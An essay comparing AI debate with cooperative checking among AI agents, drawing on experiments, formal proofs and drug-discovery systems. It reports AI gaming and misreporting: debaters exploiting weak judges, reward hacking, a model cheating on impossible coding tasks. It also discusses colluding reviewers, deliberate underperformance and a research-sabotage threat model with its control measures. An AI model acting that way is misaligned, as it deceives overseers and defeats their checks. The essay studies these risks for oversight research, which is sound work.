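In all of these experiments, the alternative to an opponent was a lone adviser, who is often dishonest by design. Jiang and colleagues instead compared debate with two advisers who cooperate. Their protocol, disagreement resolution, works as follows:

1. Two expert models answer a question separately. The experiment keeps only questions on which they disagree and one of them is right.
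2. Each expert reads the other's reasoning, lists every conflict between the two solutions and notes which side has the stronger argument on each. The aim is to find the crux, the disputed premise or step on which the disagreement turns.
3. Each expert keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. They repeat this until they agree, for at most five turns.
5. A weaker model reads their final positions and gives the verdict. It may overrule them even if they agree.

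The discussion can end in "truth consensus", where both experts hold the right answer, in an "agreement trap", where both hold a wrong one, or in "disagreement collapse", where they still disagree. In the debates used for comparison, each expert had to defend its first answer for five rounds.

The 620 questions came from three very hard multiple-choice tests: GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 formed one pair of experts, and the Chinese models GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking formed the other. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the table, "independent advice" means the judge read both experts' arguments but the experts didn't respond to each other.

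| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Independent advice | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, judge and experts, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. Debate did about as well as choosing at random between the experts' two answers. But most of cooperation's advantage came from the second pair of experts. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better when the experts never spoke to each other. Always following the stronger expert would have been right 64.6% of the time, so a developer who knew which expert that was could have skipped the discussion.

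A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence for cooperation. Jiang and colleagues dropped questions until each expert was right about half the time, so that following either one would score about 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations, cooperation then scored 59% and debate 42%. The discussion therefore moved the experts towards the truth, rather than just leading them to defer to whichever model was better overall.

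In the first pair, GPT-4o adopted Claude's answer in 86% of its turns, and in 36% of its turns it gave up a correct answer to do so. On Humanity's Last Exam, the pair scored about 38% when cooperating, compared with 57% for independent advice. Nearly all the discussions ended in agreement, so most of the failures there were agreement traps.

The experts' stated confidence was of little use for telling when they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75 and squared its distance from the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have reported high confidence almost every time.

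The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted almost every answer on which the experts agreed, and they failed to agree on only 12 questions. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how well two models can settle a question between themselves. GPT-4o-mini came close to being the judge who believes everything, and the objection to using accuracy alone applies here too. The experiment also assumed that the experts were honest. An expert trying to promote a wrong answer would only have to persuade the other expert, and nobody tested how hard that would be.

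The comparison also put debate at a disadvantage, because the debaters couldn't concede. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to find an intermediate step in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7. Claude's answer was 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o had to defend the answer 6. It proposed 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out one of the sevens, and Claude pointed this out. By the last round GPT-4o had admitted that Claude's solution was valid but was still arguing for 6. The judge picked the right answer, because it only had to count the numbers GPT-4o had used. Debate can work well when a dispute depends on such a simple check, though a concession would have ended this one sooner.

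Stronger judges benefited more from the arguments. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, the weakest judges did 6.3 percentage points better with cooperation than with debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that debate needs a judge who can recognise a refutation.

The experiment involved no training and left out questions on which both experts started with the same wrong answer. On those questions, neither method would have had a disagreement to work with. Chen, Niu and colleagues have tried cooperation on a different task, error detection, in which models look for mistakes in existing work. This task is closer to a reviewer's work than answering exam questions is.

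### What sways a human judge

People may be better judges of debates than small language models are. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges beat model judges under every method, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states a similar contrast in its title.

Debate has also helped people who started out with firm opinions, which the judges of the science-fiction stories did not have. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking either to two AI advisers on opposing sides or to one adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 4% to 10% compared with the single adviser. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained most, up to 15.2% on claims about COVID-19, but judges with sceptical beliefs also became more accurate, by 4.7%.

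People are still open to manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. Two language models had written the debates, using only facts from the story. In most of them, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick:

- Anchoring puts a favourable point early, so that it colours whatever comes later.
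- Verbosity makes the argument longer.
- Fallacies are flawed reasoning that sounds convincing, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon makes a claim sound more expert without adding to it.

The tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The tricks worked for guilty and innocent suspects alike, so they made winning depend less on being right.

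The design probably made the tricks look more powerful than they would be in a real debate. The researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side that used the trick, so the opponent never had a chance to point it out, which is the main protection that debate is supposed to offer. Pointing it out might help, since people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

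Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and hadn't pushed any of them the other way. A typical trick would presumably have less effect. But training favors whatever wins debates, so a trained debater might well learn the tricks that work.

Speaking order seemed to have the largest effect in the study. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories and kept the order the same within each. The two figures therefore come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder. Overall accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects.

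Every participant read a debate, so the study can't show whether cooperation would have protected them better. A single adviser can use jargon too, and if two advisers agreed on a badly reasoned answer, nobody would object. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments. People who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others, although they may just have been more careful readers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* proposes using several judges instead of one, which should help if the judges aren't all misled by the same things.

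### Training on the verdicts

A judge's weaknesses matter more in training, when a model can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that persuade the judge. A few projects have now trained models this way. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a version of Meta's Llama to win debates against itself, again on questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. They first trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy, because an earlier judge had believed nearly every consultant. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge became more accurate. Michael said in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this didn't clearly happen with any of the consultancy methods they tried.

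That result concerns the judge's accuracy, but for training it matters more whether the debaters themselves become more truthful or more capable. Wells and colleagues (2026) rewarded debaters according to the verdicts of a weaker language model. The debaters became more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but they also learned to exploit the judge, even though each had an opponent with a strong incentive to expose this.

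*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate with ordinary RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which is RLHF with a model supplying the judgements instead of people. The experiment used a weaker judge that stayed frozen throughout. This is a severe test because, as the Atari example showed, an agent trained against a fixed source of reward tends to find flaws in that source. Debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary RLAIF.

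This is probably the most direct evidence so far that training with an opponent helps. Many other projects that train models through games or self-correction base the reward on reference answers or the rules of a game. Here the reward came only from a judge weaker than the models it was judging, which is the situation debate was designed for. But the experiment compared this with training that gave the judge neither an opponent nor a helper. A critic that explained possible flaws to the judge, as in recursive reward modelling, might also have reduced reward hacking.

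Michael said in the talk that models still weren't very good at judging or debating, and expected debate to need the kind of investment in human feedback that companies had put into RLHF. Another difficulty is that when both debaters are wrong, the judge still has to pick a winner to reward, and it isn't obvious which choice would bring the next attempt closer to the truth.

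## When cooperative checking is better for discovery

Both debaters may be wrong, and how much that matters depends on the task. Adjudication means choosing between existing answers, one of which is usually right, while discovery means looking for an answer that nobody has proposed yet.

### Finding an answer and choosing between answers

Suppose a hospital wants an existing drug that also works against a form of leukaemia, and ten of the 2,300 approved drugs would work. If an organiser picks two at random and assigns one to each debater, there is less than a 1% chance that either drug works. The debate may establish which of the two is more likely to work, but the judge can't choose any of the other 2,298.

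Debate in its 2018 form suits this task better, because the debaters choose their own answers and each gains by naming a better drug than the other. But they have to search before the debate starts, since a debater who thinks of a better drug in round three loses by naming it. The cooperative protocol that Jiang and colleagues tested has a similar limit. Each expert could keep its answer or adopt the other's but couldn't propose a third, so these results are also about adjudication.

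A discovery needs somebody to propose the right answer and a check that accepts it:

chance of discovery = chance that someone proposes the answer × chance that the check then accepts it

If a team proposes a working drug in 2% of its attempts and the check accepts it half the time, 1% of attempts succeed. A perfect check would raise this to 2%, but proposing a working drug in 20% of attempts would raise it to 10% with the same check. The main argument for cooperation in discovery is that agents should propose more good ideas when they can share half-formed ones and drop bad ones without a penalty.

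An opponent may also get good ideas rejected because they look strange. Leike and colleagues use Move 37 by DeepMind's AlphaGo to explain why reward hacking is hard to prevent. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An evaluator has to tell creative solutions like this from loopholes, and both are surprising. Buhl and colleagues have a related worry about debate. Some truths may be accessible only through a feel for the subject, and a researcher's sense of which project is promising may be hard to defend step by step. A debater could then win by attacking a good hunch.

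### A research paper and its reviewers

Leike and colleagues describe how recursive reward modelling could work for science. One agent runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper. A second agent helps the user judge the paper by reviewing whether:

- the agent performed the experiments correctly
- the paper is clear and well written
- the result is interesting
- the result is new
- the paper reports the results accurately

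Peer reviewers routinely do this kind of work. The user could give each of the five questions to a different reviewer. No reviewer would gain by showing that another was wrong, so they could share what they found. For instance, the reviewer checking the experiments might notice a missing control and ask the reviewer checking the results whether the paper admits it.

The weak point is the list of questions. Suppose there is no real effect, and the agent analyses its data in 20 ways, each with a 5% chance of finding an effect by accident. If the analyses are independent, at least one will find an effect 64% of the time. The agent writes up that one and leaves out the others. It did the analysis correctly and reported it accurately, and the result is new, interesting and clearly written, so all five reviewers approve. Training on their approval then teaches the agent to try more analyses.

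Adversarial checking has the advantage that an opponent rewarded for finding any real flaw could look beyond the list. But it would need the agent's full records to notice the 19 missing analyses. A cooperating reviewer with those records could also find the missing analyses, if someone thought to ask about them.

### When agreement is worth more than a verdict

The earlier comparison of cooperation with debate leads to a simple rule. Let T, F and D be the chances that two cooperating experts end in true agreement, false agreement or an open dispute, and let q be the chance that the judge picks the right side of a dispute. If the judge accepts every agreement, cooperation is better when

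T + D × q > q

Because T, F and D add up to 1, this is the same as

T / (T + F) > q

The left side is the share of agreements that are true. D drops out because the judge is assumed to do equally well on open disputes under both methods. The table applies the rule to three invented pairs of experts, with a judge who settles 70% of disputes correctly.

| Experts | T | F | D | T/(T+F) | Judge right with cooperation | Judge right with debate |
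|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with different weaknesses | 80% | 10% | 10% | 89% | 87% | 70% |
| Honest, with a shared blind spot | 50% | 45% | 5% | 53% | 54% | 70% |
| Colluding | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

The colluding pair supports the same false answer nine times out of ten. The 70% for debate in that row assumes that opposed rewards stop the collusion. If one debater loses on purpose, debate fails as well.

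In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, roughly 59% of the agreements between GPT-4o and Claude were right. GPT-4o-mini was about as accurate when it judged their debates, so cooperation gained almost nothing. For the other pair of experts, roughly 70% of the agreements were right, while the judge's accuracy was roughly 50%.

The judge may do better under one method than the other. Cooperation probably settles the easier disputes and leaves the judge with the harder ones, but the experts may have narrowed those down to a single step. Any difference in the judge's performance matters little when few disputes remain. In the first row of the table, for example, cooperation would still reach 85% if the judge could only guess.

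T and F are harder to estimate. A developer could give the experts problems that people have already solved. If 89 out of 100 agreements turn out to be right, the true share is probably between 81% and 94%. But unsolved problems may be harder, and colluding experts may answer honestly when they recognise a test.

### When nobody gains by deceiving

Cooperative checking works best among honest experts, who can still make mistakes but don't hide evidence or defend an answer they have stopped believing. Adding an opponent would also take up time, because somebody has to read its objections to sound work, such as the imaginary bugs CriticGPT reported.

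But telling agents to cooperate doesn't remove their reasons to deceive. If training rewards only finished work, an agent gains by hiding a failure, even without an opponent. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had no opponent when it tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks. A developer using agents to search for a leukaemia drug could reduce this incentive by giving an agent as much credit for showing that a drug fails as for finding one that works.

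Buhl and colleagues ask how a developer could show that a particular AI system has no harmful goals, and conclude that nobody can yet make that argument convincingly. They take no position on how likely AI systems are to develop such goals. So a developer who relies on cooperation because the agents seem honest is taking a risk of unknown size.

### When a computer can check the result

The agents' motives matter less when a reliable test outside the team shows whether they succeeded. The clearest examples from 2026 are mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

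Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If human reviewers had checked these theorems and wrongly accepted one in every thousand, about 30 false theorems would have remained.

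Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They did better on a platform called Prove2Me, which linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could see which parts were ready to work on. This resembles the tree of questions in amplification, except that Lean, rather than a person, checks whether the parts together prove the original statement.

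*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping. They had general tools and a shared database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The team had to prove 60 statements, ending with the theorem itself, and a grader checked every submitted proof. The run took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one-seventh as long as the first run's. However, the agents had a head start, including 47 proved lemmas (smaller results used as steps) from the earlier project.

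Neither team needed an opponent to expose false proofs, because Lean rejects any false step. An agent therefore gains nothing by persuading the other agents of one, so F in the rule is close to zero whatever the agents' goals are.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on his own computer-checked proof, explains in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's version follows a 1995 account of the original argument. So the agents did not have to find a new route to the theorem, but they discovered the thousands of detailed steps that such an account leaves out.

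A project by the company Axiom Math on the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large family of symmetries, came closer to finding something new. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for one of the main steps and had to take another route. A cooperating team with a strict test thus found the kind of flaw an adversarial critic might look for.

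The test covers only what somebody has written in Lean. A theorem about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is true whatever it claims about them, because there are none. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think the theorem meant something. According to 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic guarded against this by using a program to confirm that the team had proved exactly the version of Fermat's theorem in Lean's standard library. A new theorem has no such reference version, so people would have to check the statement themselves.

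A valid proof also isn't evidence that the agents behaved well while writing it. In the run with 1,000 agents, each one worked without internet access, a classifier checked its commands and file edits before they ran, and a separate monitor reviewed its actions afterwards. A correct proof isn't necessarily useful, either. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is generally optimistic about AI in mathematics, but warns that putting everything into Lean hastily and badly would probably do lasting damage.

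### When knowledge is scattered or the judge is weak

Cooperation should also help when each agent has only part of the information. Suppose one agent has read that a drug blocks a certain protein, another that leukaemia cells need this protein, and a third that the drug is dangerous when taken with a common medicine. None of them could make a sensible proposal alone. In a debate, the agent arguing for the drug would leave out the danger, and the judge would hear about it only if the opponent knew.

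Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes research hypotheses, has made connections of this kind. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system suggested binimetinib, a skin-cancer drug, for frail leukaemia patients who have already had many treatments. The body breaks down binimetinib in a way that avoids a severe interaction between other leukaemia drugs and common antifungals.

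The same suggestion shows what can go wrong. Elsewhere in their paper, Gottweis and colleagues mention an earlier trial of binimetinib alone. The drug had limited effect in heavily treated patients whose leukaemia carried a certain type of mutation and had returned or resisted treatment. An agent rewarded for finding objections could have raised that result immediately.

Pooling information can also spread mistakes. Co-Scientist relies on freely available papers, so it can miss work behind paywalls and has little access to failed experiments. Gottweis and colleagues warn that it may pass on findings that other researchers can't reproduce. The argument that cooperation helps by combining scattered knowledge is also weaker for copies of one model, which start with the same information. They have different information to pool only if they read different material or run different experiments.

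A weak judge makes cooperation look better under the rule. If the judge can only guess, q is 50%, and the rule favours cooperation whenever more than half of the agreements are true. This is common in discovery, because nobody knows the answer yet. But a judge who can't settle a dispute probably can't recognise a false agreement either. With a weaker judge, the result depends more on the experts being honest and making different mistakes, and a weak judge will struggle to check either condition. It may be better to strengthen the judge, for example with an experiment.

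### An AI co-scientist and its laboratory tests

Google introduced Co-Scientist in 2025 and published a fuller evaluation in the journal *Nature* in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes it as a coalition of agents built on the Gemini model, each with its own job:

- A generation agent proposes hypotheses.
- A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the search stays broad.
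- A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
- A ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs, sometimes in simulated debates.
- An evolution agent improves and combines the leading hypotheses.
- A meta-review agent looks for lessons across the debates and writes the final proposal.

Hypotheses compete with each other, and no agent is penalised when one loses. The agents can therefore revise a losing hypothesis or merge it with the winner, which the rules of debate forbid. Most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses.

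The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 200 points means an expected win rate of about 76%. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system spent more time on them. This is weak evidence of quality, because the system's own ranking agent decides the matches, and later hypotheses may win more of them without being better. When Gottweis and colleagues removed or changed single components, they found that the simulated debates substantially improved the ranking and made it depend less on which hypothesis came first.

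Human experts compared Co-Scientist with three ordinary models on 11 research goals. It had the best average rank, but that average was 2.36, where 1 is best and random ranking would give 2.5.

The laboratory tests are more informative. The system searched 2,300 approved drugs for leukaemia treatments, and oncologists chose five of its 30 leading candidates for testing. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers then asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked the top three, and one of them, KIRA6, also inhibited leukaemia cells.

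KIRA6 worked very unevenly. The table gives the concentration needed for half of its maximum effect, so lower numbers mean a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| Leukaemia, KG-1a | 10 |
| Leukaemia, NOMO-1 | 144 |
| Leukaemia, HL-60 | 870 |
| Leukaemia, MOLM-13 | 1,750 |
| Control cells without leukaemia | 180 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells. But in two of the four leukaemia lines, the drug needed a higher concentration than in the controls, so a dose that harmed those leukaemia cells would probably harm healthy ones first.

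The researchers also tested drugs against three targets Co-Scientist had suggested for liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. Two of the drugs reduced scarring in lab-grown miniature livers, and one of them was already approved for a cancer. In a third project, scientists asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its top hypothesis matched a discovery they had made but not yet published. That is good evidence that it can propose an answer that isn't in the literature, though the scientists had chosen a question they knew had an answer.

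Four of the eight single drugs tested against leukaemia worked, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have worked if the oncologists had made their own list. The laboratory tests also don't separate the effect of cooperation from that of the simulated debates, and people chose what to test. *Nature* published a paper on a second system, Robin, on the same day, and Nature Asia notes that both teams want a scientist always involved.

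### Trying to break the result

Drugs can be tested on cells, but much research only reanalyses existing data. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that AI agents are dangerous in this kind of research. Each attempt at writing software can rule out mistakes, because the program has to run and pass its tests, whereas each new analysis of a fixed dataset may just add another plausible explanation.

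They demonstrated this using data from a US health survey from 2017–2018. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and another to find no link. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first found that people with 10 units more vitamin D scored 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second found essentially no difference.

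The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent's estimate was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first. The disputed effect is also tiny on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Still, using the same data, one agent could have published a discovery and the other a failure to find one.

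Fa and Culjak propose that every such claim should come with the best attempt to prove it wrong. The agent that produced the analysis would also look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to break its conclusion. Journals would ask for the data analysis in a form that reviewers' own agents could run and attack. This used to take too much work, but an agent that can produce analyses with almost no effort can produce refutations just as easily. The approach is adversarial towards the claim, though the agents needn't have opposed rewards. Its weakness is that an agent checking its own work isn't independent and is likely to overlook its own mistakes.

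*Against Homogeneous Consensus*, a 2026 position paper, argues that models trained to be coherent and to agree will reinforce whatever most scientists already believe. It proposes pairing a Proposer, which follows the consensus, with a Challenger, which tries to refute it. In a simulation about the causes of Alzheimer's disease, this pairing raised the hypothesis that infections play a role, which agents seeking consensus had ignored. The simulation doesn't test whether the hypothesis is true or whether such pairs make more discoveries, but it does suggest that disagreement can widen a search as well as check its results. A cooperating team could get some of the same benefit by asking each member to develop a different theory.

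*Adversarial Review* tests what a critic adds to a cooperating team of coding agents. A main agent writes code, a reviewer evaluates it, and a critic looks for problems in the review before the main agent changes anything. On one set of programming problems, this team of three did better than a team of six. On a code-reviewing test, however, adding a critic wasn't enough by itself, because the agents in the basic version reached false consensus, agreeing without enough evidence. After the researchers added written constraints, the team got the best score of the methods they tested.

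### Searching together, then checking with an opponent

These results suggest using cooperative methods to find candidate ideas and adversarial methods to test them. Adversarial testing is especially important in discovery because most new ideas are wrong.

Suppose a team proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and a check accepts 90% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. It accepts 9 true hypotheses and 99 false ones, so only 8% of the accepted hypotheses are true. After a second, independent check of the same quality, the share is 45%, and after a third it is 88%. If all three checks miss the same kinds of error, the second and third add much less. Each check also rejects some true hypotheses, and three checks together reject about a quarter of them.

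The checker should therefore be a different model from the one that did the search, if possible, and should be rewarded for finding real flaws. A developer can still let the searching models share evidence freely and revise their conclusions. If an experiment can settle the question, the adversarial check is needed only to choose which hypotheses are worth the expense of testing. Its weaknesses matter much more when no experiment is possible, because it may then be the last protection against a false result.

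### When the researcher may be a saboteur

Cooperation is least safe when the AI doing the research may want it to fail. Buhl and colleagues consider an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by faking data, designing misleading experiments or putting false claims in its papers. If the reviewers are copies of that agent and share its aims, they can cooperate with it in the sabotage.

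In the proposed design, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The developer uses debate to train the agent to be honest, both before and during its use. It also trains a version of the model as a checker to debate questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The developer uses the paper only if it passes several debates in a row.

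The safety argument tolerates some bad actions, provided that training keeps their share low and that successful sabotage would take more of them than that share allows in one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and at most 1% of them are bad, which allows up to ten bad actions. The company is probably safe if sabotage takes 50, but not if changing one number in a table is enough. Buhl and colleagues hope that the repeated debates make such simple sabotage impossible, but say that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

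They also acknowledge that a paper could mislead people without containing a false statement, and that separate runs might coordinate despite the resets. Their argument covers only settings where a few errors can't do great harm.

An agent could also sabotage the search by leaving out its best idea. The checker can ask whether the paper is informative, but when nobody knows the answer, an agent that hides a discovery looks just like one that never made the discovery. Giving the same question to a second, separately trained team would offer some protection, unless that team had the same reason to hide what it found.
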